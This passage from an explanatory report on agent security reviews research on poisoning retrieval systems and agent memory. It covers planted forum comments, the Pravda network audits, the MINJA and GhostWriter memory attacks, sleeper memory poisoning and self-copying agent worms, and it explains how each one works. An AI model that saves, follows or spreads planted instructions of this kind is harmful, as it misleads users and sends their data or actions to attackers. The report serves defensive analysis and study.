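The planted text affected 22% to 37% of all reports, which is high for one short comment. The paper's abstract says that 38% to 51% of reports cited the text, but in the detailed results that range is the share of reports that mentioned the invented name when the agent had retrieved the page.

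Success depended on the topic as well as the agent. After retrieving the page, STORM recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 100% of reports and Co-STORM did so in 67%, but they mentioned an invented cryptocurrency in 0% and 30% respectively. The researchers suspect that models treat unknown cryptocurrencies more sceptically. Two groups of questions about dietary supplements produced almost no exposure because few user-generated pages recurred in those searches.

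The main results also assume that the attacker's words appear in the search snippet. A snippet is about 25 words long, and the search engine chooses which words to show, so a real comment might never appear in it. The researchers partly addressed this by adding about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads on three pages per topic. The planted text was then at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, and 18% to 31% of all reports still mentioned the invented name. The researchers didn't test how long such comments would survive moderation, and they chose the target pages from logs of the agents' searches, which an attacker wouldn't have for a commercial product.

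For commercial agents, the researchers could observe only citations. User-generated pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only three of the 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. Gemini may therefore be exposed to such attacks, although nobody has shown that one would work on it. OpenAI's agent could also be exposed despite its low figure, because an agent can read a page without citing it.

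After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit reported that people were already posting content meant to influence AI answers. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions based on posts in similar forums, and 10% of its reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. The moderators' account is evidence that people are attempting this, and the simulation shows what they could achieve, but neither shows how often a real chatbot has recommended something because of a planted comment.

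### Is the Pravda network steering chatbots?

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites were hard to use and had few human readers, so the organisation suggested that the articles might be intended for AI models.

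The following month, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. For each claim, it gave every chatbot a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request of the kind a propagandist might make. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

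Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result later that year, in a small study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots questions related to disinformation. Only 5% of the answers repeated a false claim, and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. Most of these references came in answers to questions on which little reliable material existed, a gap known as a data void. The researchers concluded that data voids explained the references better than successful manipulation did.

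Differences in the questions probably explain much of the disagreement. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have promoted, and two of its three ways of asking pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. That is a reasonable stress test, but the 33% doesn't estimate what ordinary users see. Phrasing also mattered in a third audit, reported in October 2025 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, which put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, with a rate of just over a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for malicious ones. This audit counted citations of Russian state-linked media in general, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of the other two.

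The evidence of intent is circumstantial, resting on the number of articles and the design of the sites, which would also fit an operation that was paid by volume or badly run. The evidence of exposure is stronger, because chatbots did link to the network's pages, although mainly when asked about the kinds of stories it promotes. The effect on answers is the least certain, because other Russian outlets spread many of the same claims, and a chatbot that repeats one may have found it elsewhere or learned it in training.

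Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also both be true explanations. In the poisoning benchmark, the same planted passages succeeded 62% of the time when correct passages were scarce and 3% when they were plentiful. A propaganda network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids whether or not anyone targeted them. A chatbot's developer could measure the effect by comparing answers to the same questions with the network's sites blocked from retrieval and with them available. The three audits couldn't make this comparison because they tested the chatbots from outside.

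## How can an attacker make a system store the harmful record itself?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wrote the harmful text and the system later retrieved it as written. An agent with memory writes its own records, so an attacker who controls a question, email, web page or tool result that the agent handles can try to make it write a harmful one. For example, the espresso company's rival could pose as a customer and thank the help desk for confirming that the K4's filter lasts 1,000 litres. If the company's assistant saves that as a fact, the store will contain a false record in the assistant's own words, even though the rival never had access to the store.

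The result resembles the false permissions that agents can create without any attacker, and it is similarly hard to trace. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that current agents have no robust way to track where a stored record came from, yet trust it once they retrieve it. In tests described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an agent's notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. An ordinary prompt injection must be in the model's context each time it works, whereas a memory attack can keep working after one successful write.

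### Four steps from reading to acting

The agent has to read the attacker's text, write a record based on it, retrieve that record later, and act on it. The probability of harm is therefore

P(harm) = P(exposed) × P(written | exposed) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acts | retrieved)

where each factor after the first counts only the cases that got through the previous step.

Suppose the espresso company's assistant saves the false figure 60% of the time when it reads the rival's email. Suppose also that it retrieves a saved figure for 50% of questions about K4 filters and repeats a retrieved figure in 80% of its answers. The attack then succeeds for 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24%, of those questions. If a spam filter blocks nine in ten such emails, the rate falls to 2.4%.

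A paper could report any of these numbers as the attack's success rate. The 80% correctly describes how the model treats retrieved records, but it would overstate the danger to the company more than threefold, even if every email got through. Lin and colleagues warn about this and give a real example, an attack called InjecMEM. It succeeded in 76.6% of the attempts where the agent retrieved the harmful record, but in only 35.6% of all attempts. The agent must therefore have retrieved the record in a little under half of the attempts.

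### Asking questions until the memory is wrong

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses an agent as any other user would. The attack, called MINJA, assumes that all users share one memory. For each new question, the agent retrieves three to five similar past questions, with the reasoning used to answer them, and uses them as examples. In one test, an agent looks up hospital records, and the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data.

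The agent wouldn't normally answer a question about A by looking up B, so the attacker adds a false explanation to the question, claiming that A's data is now stored under B. The agent repeats this claim as the first step of its reasoning and looks up B, and the system saves the exchange. The attacker then asks again several times, leaving out a little more of the explanation each time. The agent keeps looking up B because it now retrieves its own earlier records as examples.

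By the end, the memory contains an ordinary question about A followed by the agent's own reasoning, which leads to B. When another user asks about A, the retriever is likely to pick this record because the questions are similar. The attack feeds the agent's output back to it, much as happened with the generated articles in the web simulations, except that here an attacker steers the output.

Dong and colleagues tested six combinations of agent, model and dataset. On average, the agents produced the harmful reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and later for 76.8% of other users' questions about the target. The second figure isn't a share of the first, because the researchers tested the agents after all the attack questions, whether or not each had worked. Success ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients to 98.9% for steering a shopping agent to a different product. The agents ran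 on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

The memories were also small. For most targets, the researchers mixed 15 attack questions with 50 ordinary ones. When they increased the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the patient attack's success fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. Questions about different patients are short and similar, so ordinary records probably took some of the few places in the context. The same increase reduced the success of a medication-swapping attack only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and it barely affected the shopping attack. A large memory may therefore protect some kinds of question much better than others.

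The most restrictive assumption is that users share a memory. If each user has a separate one, an attacker would first have to get into the victim's account. Dong and colleagues consider this feasible, but it is a different and harder attack. Where users share a memory, asking them to rate answers before the agent saves them wouldn't help much, because attackers would be rating the answers to their own questions.

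### Documents that plant false memories about the user

An attacker can plant false records in a user's private memory store through material the user asks the assistant to read. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied documents that cause an assistant to save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a standing wish to have files uploaded to a certain address. The memory does nothing until a later conversation touches on its subject, so the researchers call the attack sleeper memory poisoning.

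The attacker can't see the memory or take part in the later conversation. To find wording that would work in many documents, the researchers had one language model propose candidates and another explain why they failed. They tested the best wording on 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code.

When the models managed their own memory, they saved between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false memories about a user's beliefs and preferences. They saved between 6.5% (Sonnet 4.6) and 97.0% (GPT-5.4) of the false memories meant to change what an agent does, such as how it handles files. A separate model that selected memories for each request picked the false one for 90% to 98% of requests related to its subject and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones.

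The paper's abstract emphasises the last step, in which agents that had retrieved a false memory acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 60%, but it rarely saved such memories in the first place, and multiplying its rates for writing, retrieval and action gives less than 4%. Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end rates of 3.0% to 66.0% for related agent tasks and 41.0% to 73.9% for memories about beliefs and preferences.

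These differences depend only partly on the model. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tool of a Claude or Gemini assistant. A developer can therefore make the same model safer or more vulnerable by changing how the software presents outside text.

### An email with no instructions in it

Some personal assistants read incoming mail without being asked, so an attacker only has to send a message. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes one such attack, called GhostWriter. In one example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

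The researchers tested 16 such scenarios with emails and calendar invitations on five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) and four models. The agents saved the harmful content about 98% of the time. Agents of this kind tend to save nearly everything they read, so the high rate is weak evidence that the attack was skillful. Mem0 and ExpeL were exceptions because they rewrite content before saving it and sometimes lose the harmful part.

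The retrieval rate averaged about 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but fell as low as 57% with the other two models. The agents then behaved as the attacker wanted about 60% of the time. Torres and colleagues describe this as the rate "after retrieval", so the share of all emails that led to harm was probably lower. The memories covered only five simulated working days, and the attacker could write each email to resemble others about the targeted request. With a full inbox, the harmful record would compete with more records for retrieval.

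Many of the harmful emails stated a false fact or made a polite request instead of giving a command, which makes them hard to recognise as attacks. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of the emails written as instructions but only 6% of the others. An email about a changed address, for example, is suspicious only if the address is wrong, and no one can tell that from the text alone.

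ExpeL was the least vulnerable of the five systems to GhostWriter, with success rates of 28% to 63% at the last step. It stores records of past tasks, and the model seems to treat these as examples rather than facts it must accept. But ExpeL was the most vulnerable to a standard prompt injection, which is meant to take control immediately. That attack succeeded 92% of the time on ExpeL and almost never on most of the other systems.

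### Four routes into memory

An agent can write to memory for several reasons, and an attacker can exploit each in a different way. Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes, which they call write channels:

- Something in the agent's input tells it to save a particular piece of information.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save anything useful, and it decides that some text qualifies.
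- The conversation gets too long or ends, and the agent condenses it into a summary that it keeps.
- The agent completes a task and saves the steps as a skill, a procedure that it will follow next time.

They trace the attacks to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which doesn't reliably separate instructions from data or track which source each statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and lack an instruction to leave untrusted sources out of summaries. The other five are in the software. It puts all sources in one context, saves records without checking them, lets an outsider force a summary by sending a long enough text, and adds new skills without checking them. An agent that refines its skills may also build on a harmful step because the step ran without an error.

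The MPBench benchmark has 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack. The researchers ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, and checked whether the harmful instruction was in memory after the first session. They then started a new session with a related request. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each agent stored the instruction and the percentage of stored instructions it followed. The "Overall" columns show the product of these two rates.

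| Attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, followed if stored | OpenClaw, overall | HERMES, stored | HERMES, followed if stored | HERMES, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Claim repeated until the summary includes it | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
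| False fact that looks worth saving | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| Invented record of a successful task | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Task that becomes a harmful skill | – | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |

OpenClaw doesn't save skills in this way, so the last attack doesn't apply to it.

The overall rate, averaged over the attacks, is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES saves information more freely and condenses its memory sooner. It also loads saved memories at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves them only if it runs a search. These features help an agent remember over long tasks, and Dash and colleagues conclude that they make it correspondingly easier to poison. This pattern is plausible but not yet established, since the comparison covers only two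 agents.

The table also shows why averaged conditional rates are hard to combine. The paper's summary gives averages across both agents of 50.46% for storing harmful records and 41.05% for following them once stored. Multiplying these gives about 21%, but the average of the two agents' overall rates is 24%, because the agent that stored more harmful records was also more likely to follow them.

Repetition also misled the memory writers in the purchasing histories, but here an attacker supplies it on purpose. MPBench may have made the attacks look weaker because, for email, web pages and Slack messages, the researchers labelled the harmful text and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A real system might not do this.

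### How one poisoned result affects later tasks

A single follow-up request can't show how long a harmful record stays active or whether it produces others. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents work through sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker controls only one tool result, usually in the first task, and adds text to it that asks for harmful behaviour. After that, the agent does ordinary work, so the attack can persist only through its memory.

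The researchers ran 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna with each of five memory systems. They first used a basic text, then had another model improve it for each memory system based on its results in trial runs. The table gives percentages for the improved text, with the basic text's overall rate in the last column.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed if retrieved | Followed in later tasks | Same, basic text |
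|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 30.6 | 30.4 | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 64.1 | 46.3 | 15.3 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 29.3 | 21.0 | 7.9 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 20.4 |

The figures under "Retrieved in later tasks" cover every later task, including tasks in runs where the agent stored nothing harmful. The overall rate is therefore each figure multiplied by the one in the next column, with no separate factor for storing.

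Graphiti stored the harmful text every time but was the least affected of the five systems, so an operator who checked only the store would have rated it the worst. It keeps whole episodes but retrieves short facts about how things are related. In a run that the researchers inspected, the harmful instruction was in the stored episode but not in those facts. A-MEM searches complete notes about earlier sessions, and Memora can follow links from a fact back to the original episode, so both usually returned the instruction to the model. Mem0 extracts facts when it saves, and it stored the harmful text least often, as it also tended to in the GhostWriter tests.

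The harmful records also multiplied. When an agent followed the instruction, its memory could save that action as a new record, which then looked like a precedent. With the improved text, 37% (Graphiti) to 63% (A-MEM) of the tasks in which an agent retrieved harmful material involved at least one of these later records. As with an agent's own mistakes, deleting only the original would have left the later records in place.

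The attack weakened considerably when the memory already contained about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks switched between subjects. The agents followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and Letta, which had the highest rate in the table, never did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the earlier conversations may have influenced which new information Letta kept in the core memory that it always shows the model. Memora's agents followed the instruction in 5.3% of tasks, but they did so at least once in 45.2% of their runs, and a single wrongly forwarded invoice could be enough for an attacker.

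### Messages that copy themselves

If an agent also sends messages, its output can carry the attack to other people's agents. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, a worm targeting email assistants that use RAG. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the worm's text into three parts: one meant to override the assistant's other instructions, one meant to make it copy the whole text into its output, and one meant to make it do something harmful, such as leak private information.

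When the message arrives, the recipient's assistant stores it automatically. Later, when the user asks for help with another email, the retriever picks the stored message as relevant. The model follows the message's instructions and copies its text into the new email. The next recipient's assistant stores that email, and the process can repeat without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link.

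For the worm to spread, each assistant has to store incoming mail without checking it, retrieve the message for a later task, follow its instructions, and include the result in an email to someone with a similarly vulnerable assistant. In a controlled test with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose emails became public, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant under one configuration. At that rate, the outbreak would grow only if each compromised assistant sent, on average, more than five such messages to vulnerable assistants that the worm hadn't yet reached.

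The worm's need to copy itself also makes it easier to detect. A detector that looked for output suspiciously similar to the input caught every copy in the researchers' test data and falsely flagged 1.5% of other messages. The study showed that such a worm was possible, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that nobody had observed one spreading uncontrolled through public email.

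Morris II attacked models that are now obsolete. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the technique still worked on more recent systems. The paper tested it with Falcon3, an open model from December 2024 that is now also old.

Newer work targets general agents rather than email assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an attack that hides in files that agents load automatically at startup, so it survives a restart and can pass between different agent programs. In *AgentWorm* (2026), agents accept the attacker's instructions as legitimate updates about coordinating their work and pass them on. *AgentWorm* claims to be the first to demonstrate the whole chain, from infection to repeated spread, in a "production-scale ecosystem". Researchers built both attacks, so they are evidence of what current agents may allow, not of worms already in circulation.

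### Demonstrations on real products and attacks in use

Most of these experiments ran in test environments, but Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their documents by hand in the ordinary web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) and Claude (Sonnet 4.6) each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The researchers chose documents that had already worked in their main tests, so these results don't estimate how often an attack would succeed in general. They also cover only the step of saving the memory. Still, they show that the products' memory features would accept a false record from a document, despite whatever protections their developers had added.

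Dash and colleagues say "real-world incidents" have illustrated the risk in systems including Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. For these two, they cite 2025 reports by the security researcher Johann Rehberger and by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Like the ChatGPT tests, these were demonstrations by people looking for weaknesses, and they don't show that criminals were using the method.

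In February 2026, Microsoft's security team described companies that plant recommendations in AI assistants' memories for profit, a practice it called AI Recommendation Poisoning. This is the clearest sign that the attack is used outside research, and Yang and colleagues cite it as threat intelligence (information about what attackers are doing). The motive is the same as for the promotional comments on Reddit, but a comment affects an answer only if the agent retrieves that page, while a saved preference can affect the user's later requests on the subject wherever the agent searches.

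The account is evidence that businesses are attempting this, but it doesn't show that many users have received biased recommendations. An assistant would have to save the planted text, retrieve it when the user asked about a relevant product, and let it change the answer. The laboratory rates for these steps vary too much between models and memory systems to estimate how many users have been affected.

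## How can these failures be classified and told apart?

A store may give the wrong filter life for the K4 espresso machine because software split a table in the manual, because a content site published an unchecked guide, or because a rival sent an email. These causes need different repairs even though they produce the same wrong answer. Re-indexing the manual fixes the split table, but it doesn't stop a rival from sending another email.

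Each existing classification covers part of this problem. Security organisations list attack techniques and weaknesses, while researchers who study agent memory sort failures by the stage at which they begin.

### Catalogues of attacks and weaknesses

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS separates actions that a single attack often combines. *Retrieval Content Crafting* covers writing text that users' questions will retrieve, and *RAG Poisoning* covers getting that text into the indexed data. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers leaving content where an agent's tools will pick it up. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers manipulating the text an agent works from, within one conversation or, under the sub-entry *Memory*, across sessions.

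In MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection*, the attacker formats part of a document so that the model reads it as a separate search result, possibly with a forged title, author and date. One stored file can then look like two sources. The false entry can't be deleted directly because it sits inside an ordinary record.

All six definitions describe what adversaries may do. An investigator could file the rival's email under ATLAS but would find no entry for a help article that the company's own software got wrong. The entries also give little information about harm. *RAG Poisoning*, for example, covers both false information and hidden commands, which can have very different effects.

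OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes lists of weaknesses that developers should check for. Its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers flaws in how a RAG system generates, stores or retrieves embeddings. It mentions "malicious actions (intentional or unintentional)", an odd phrase that leaves room for accidents. The number "LLM08" needs its year because the 2026 edition kept the ten categories but reordered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

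In December 2025, OWASP announced a separate list for AI agents that includes an entry called Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) (OWASP, 2025). In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead describes the core issue as an agent that carries untrusted input forward. This description could cover honest mistakes, since a confused customer's email is also untrusted input. But the one-sentence summary in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* mentions only adversaries who poison RAG stores, memory or context windows. Under either description, the entry identifies which part of a system a developer needs to protect, but an investigator still has to work out what went wrong in a particular case.

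### Finding the stage where an error began

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies memory errors by the stage at which they occur. A writing error puts a false, incomplete or outdated record into the store. In a retrieval error, the store contains the right record, but the system misses it or ranks it below misleading ones. In a composition error, the model has the information it needs but reasons badly from it.

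Their example is an assistant with three memories: ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, a friend of the user took it for a headache and felt better, and a common painkiller is recommended for headaches. At the writing stage, the assistant might turn the friend's experience into a general claim that ibuprofen works. At retrieval, it might find the friend's story and the recommendation but miss the warning.

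To locate an error when a correct answer exists, Ha and colleagues work backwards with up to three checks:

1. Could a careful reader get the correct answer from the retrieved records? If so, the fault lies in composition or in the quality of retrieval, depending on whether a better reasoner or a better retriever would have fixed it.
2. If not, is the answer anywhere in the store? If so, retrieval missed it.
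3. If not, is it in the original conversation? If so, the system failed when writing the memory.

They applied this scheme to a random sample of 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems. When the conversation contained the answer, 63.8% of errors began at retrieval. When it didn't, and the system should have declined to answer, 97.7% began at writing, because the store contained an unsupported claim. GPT-5.2 labelled the errors, and human reviewers agreed with 93% of its detailed labels. The sample comes from one benchmark of long conversations, so the proportions may not apply to a company knowledge base or the web.

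The order of the checks can also hide a false record's role in a failure. Suppose an agent retrieves a correct record and a false one, and follows the false one. The first check finds the correct answer in the retrieved text, so the scheme can label the failure a retrieval error caused by conflicting context, even though the false record entered the store before retrieval.

The scheme has no category for attackers. It also treats the original conversation as the truth, so it isn't designed for cases where someone lies in the conversation and the system records the lie accurately.

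Lin and colleagues organise attacks on agent memory into six phases, and the false figure in the rival's email could pass through all of them. The assistant saves the figure (write), condenses it into a general maintenance tip (store), finds the tip when a customer asks about filters (retrieve) and orders too few replacement filters (execute). Another department's agent then picks up the tip from a shared memory (share and propagate). An employee later deletes the original note, but the shared copy remains (forget and rollback).

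The phase where an attack enters may not be the best place to stop it. In this example, the company might have more success checking orders than recognising the email.

The survey combines each phase with four security objectives. Integrity means that records keep their correct information and authority, confidentiality means that they don't reach the wrong people, and availability means that legitimate records remain usable. The fourth objective, governance, means accountable control over how records are admitted, derived, accessed, recovered and deleted. Governance overlaps with the other three, so the survey doesn't count governance failures as a separate kind.

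Lin and colleagues discuss harm without an attacker, but their phases and objectives don't distinguish it from an attack. Their framework is about an agent's memory, so it largely leaves out pages that stay on the web and never enter one. None of the four objectives clearly covers a loss of variety, since a hundred accurate articles copied from one source can leave every record correct, private and available.

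A record that was harmless where it began can also become harmful where a system reuses it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, therefore classify changes to stored information as well as the places that hold it. They separate permission to store a record from permission for it to influence a later decision, which they call activation authority. In the catering order, the supplier category was accurate and belonged in the company's files, but it had no authority over what the buyer could purchase.

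### A combined classification

This report combines these schemes in the table below, which is not an established standard. The stages come mainly from *MEMGUARD* and the focus on security and spread mainly from Lin and colleagues; the table also adds the origin of each failure. "Indiscriminate publishing" means putting generated text online in bulk with little checking and without trying to change any particular answer.

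The stages also need an addition that separates "source" failures, where a text was already false or harmful when it entered the corpus, from "writing" failures, where the system created the bad record itself.

| Origin | Route of return | Stage first corrupted | Property harmed | Ability to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A help-desk agent turns a misread table into an article | Storage | Accuracy | High, because staff and other sites copy the article |
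| Error | An agent's memory shows a permission that nobody gave | Writing | Authority | Moderate, because the agent's own log can produce more false permissions |
| Error | A shared memory returns one user's records to another | Retrieval | Confidentiality | Low, unless the second user's agent saves them |
| Indiscriminate publishing | A search tool finds many articles with the same few sources | Retrieval | Independence of sources | High, because answers become new articles |
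| Indiscriminate publishing | A search tool finds an article with an invented fact | Source | Accuracy | High, if other sites repeat it |
| Adversary | A retriever finds a planted false passage | Source | Accuracy | Low, unless someone republishes the answer |
| Adversary | A retriever finds a document that causes refusals | Source | Availability | Low, because a refusal contains little to copy |
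| Adversary | An agent saves a claim or command from an email | Writing | Authority or confidentiality | High, because later actions create new records and messages |

The spread ratings are judgements based on the mechanisms, since researchers have measured spread for only a few of these rows. The rows cover common cases, and others exist. For example, a typing error in the printed manual would begin at the source, and an attacker with database access could corrupt storage directly. MPBench's six attack classes mostly belong in the last row because they are different ways of getting an agent to write a harmful record.

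Each kind of harm has a different security implication. With accuracy, the main danger is that someone acts on a wrong answer.

Refusals deny people information they are entitled to, which could be serious if a company's security staff rely on the system during an emergency. They can also happen without an attack. Lin and colleagues note that aggressive filtering can make legitimate records unavailable, and in Cerruti and colleagues' experiments, agents that read their own logs carried out fewer legitimate requests.

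Disclosure doesn't require an attacker either. Lin and colleagues describe tests with synthetic users in which one user's question retrieved another's records because the system stored everyone's memories together. In other simulations, agents repeated or assumed personal details about a user. This prompted the user to reveal more, and the agents' stored profile of the user grew.

False authority is probably the most dangerous failure for agents that can spend money or change files, because the harm occurs before anyone reads an answer. It can arise when a summary states a customer's guess as fact, when an agent treats a log entry as permission, or when an attacker forges a document's author and date.

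Dependence on fewer independent sources could make the other failures worse. If fifty pages about K4 filters derive from one article, an error in that article may appear in all of them. An attacker would also have fewer sources to imitate or outrank. This is an inference, because Yu and colleagues didn't test harmful pages in search results already dominated by generated pages, and Zhang and colleagues' poisoning benchmark didn't compare independent passages with copies of one another.

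### Replaying the question

An investigator can learn what a record does by changing it and asking the question again. Cerruti and colleagues did this by replacing an agent's memory with a correct one and changing nothing else. Zhu and colleagues compared a bad lesson, a corrected lesson and no lesson. The procedure proposed below extends those tests to a corpus, but it is not a validated standard.

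1. Save the question, the retrieved records, the model version and the settings. Ask the question many times without changing anything, because a model's answers vary by chance.
2. Remove the suspect record and repeat the runs. If the error becomes much less common, the record probably contributed to it. If it doesn't, copies may still be in the corpus.
3. Put a corrected record in the same place, with similar wording and length. This keeps the rest of the context similar, whereas removing a record lets another passage take its place.
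4. Ask the question using an independent corpus, meaning one whose facts come from separate measurements or observations. If the error persists, the model may have learned it in training or misunderstood the question.
5. Trace the record's ancestry in both directions, to find what it came from and which other records came from it. Then repeat the removal with the whole family.

Suppose the espresso company's assistant keeps saying that the K4's filter lasts 400 litres, when the correct figure is 200. Staff suspect the help article and ask the question 50 times with each version of the corpus. The results, which are invented, look like this:

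| Corpus | Answers of 400 litres, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46 |
| Help article removed | 41 |
| Help article corrected | 27 |
| Independent corpus (the laboratory's own filter tests) | 0 |
| Help article, handbook and blog post removed | 9 |
| Same three removed, manual re-indexed with its table headings | 1 |

Removing the article lowers the error rate from 92% to 82%, which could be chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and n is the number of runs for each, the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference is

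1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here that is 13 percentage points, more than the observed drop of 10. Correcting the article has a clearer effect, lowering the rate by 38 points with a margin of about 16. But this doesn't prove the old article caused the errors, because the corrected version also adds a true statement that the assistant can use, and some of the improvement could come from that.

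The laboratory's data show that whether the model gives the wrong figure depends on what it reads. Staff then trace the figure and find that the trainer's handbook and the coffee blog both took it from the article. When they exclude all three sources, the rate falls by 74 points, again with a margin of 13. The article had seemed almost harmless on its own because the model was getting the same figure from the copies.

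Nine wrong answers remain. The article cites a closed support case and, according to the case log, the assistant took its figure from a part of the manual's table that had lost its heading. Re-indexing the table leaves one wrong answer. Staff can now classify the failure as an error that began in storage, returned through the knowledge base, harmed accuracy and spread to two other documents.

The company could have skipped most of these runs if the handbook and the blog post had cited the article. Without citations, staff have to use dates and similar wording to guess which text was based on which, and two authors who used the same manual can look as though one copied the other.

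### Why the first fault is hard to locate

Replaying is harder when an agent searches several times, because each result affects what it searches for next. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) took questions that need two or more searches, changed the evidence from one search, or hop, and let the agent continue. When the final answer was wrong, they tested whether different methods could identify the altered hop.

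The test most relevant to false records used otherwise suitable documents with one fact changed. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the percentage of failures each method traced to the correct hop.

| Method | Fault at hop 1 (91 failures) | Fault at hop 2 (51 failures) | Fault at hop 3 (35 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the first hop whose documents don't support the correct answer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
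| Have a language model read the full record | 43 | 49 | 57 |
| Repair one hop and keep the later ones | 88 | 59 | – |
| Repair one hop and rerun the later ones | 92 | 14 | – |

The first method's perfect score at hop 1 means little. Early documents often lack the final answer even when nothing is wrong, so the method identified hop 1 as the fault every time. The two repair methods could try only two hops, so they could not identify a fault at the third. At hop 2, the difference between the language model's 49% and single-hop repair's 59% was not statistically significant.

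Rerunning the later hops probably scores low because of the order of the tests. The method repairs hop 1 first and then repeats everything after it. If the fault was at hop 2, the new search replaces the altered evidence with a clean copy, so the answer becomes correct and the method wrongly attributes the fault to hop 1. Keeping the later hops unchanged avoids this error, but if a fault at hop 1 has already led to bad searches, repairing only hop 1 may leave the answer wrong. An investigator should therefore try both methods and treat agreement between them as stronger evidence than either result alone.

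One question asked for the president of a country that had set up a commission with Indonesia. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at the second hop, and the agent answered that the documents didn't name the president. The language model attributed the failure to hop 3, and rerunning the later hops pointed to hop 1. Only the method that repaired a single hop and kept the others correctly identified hop 2.

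The example also shows that a wrong answer doesn't have to resemble the false record that caused it. Across all three hops, 177 of the 527 altered runs ended in a wrong answer, but only 60 of those answers contained the planted value. Searching the corpus for the text of a wrong answer could therefore often miss the record responsible.

More obvious faults, such as missing or irrelevant documents, were no easier to trace when they occurred later in the process. In a separate test on three-hop questions, the best methods identified between 25% and 48% of faults at the second and third hops. Choosing a hop at random would be right about a third of the time.

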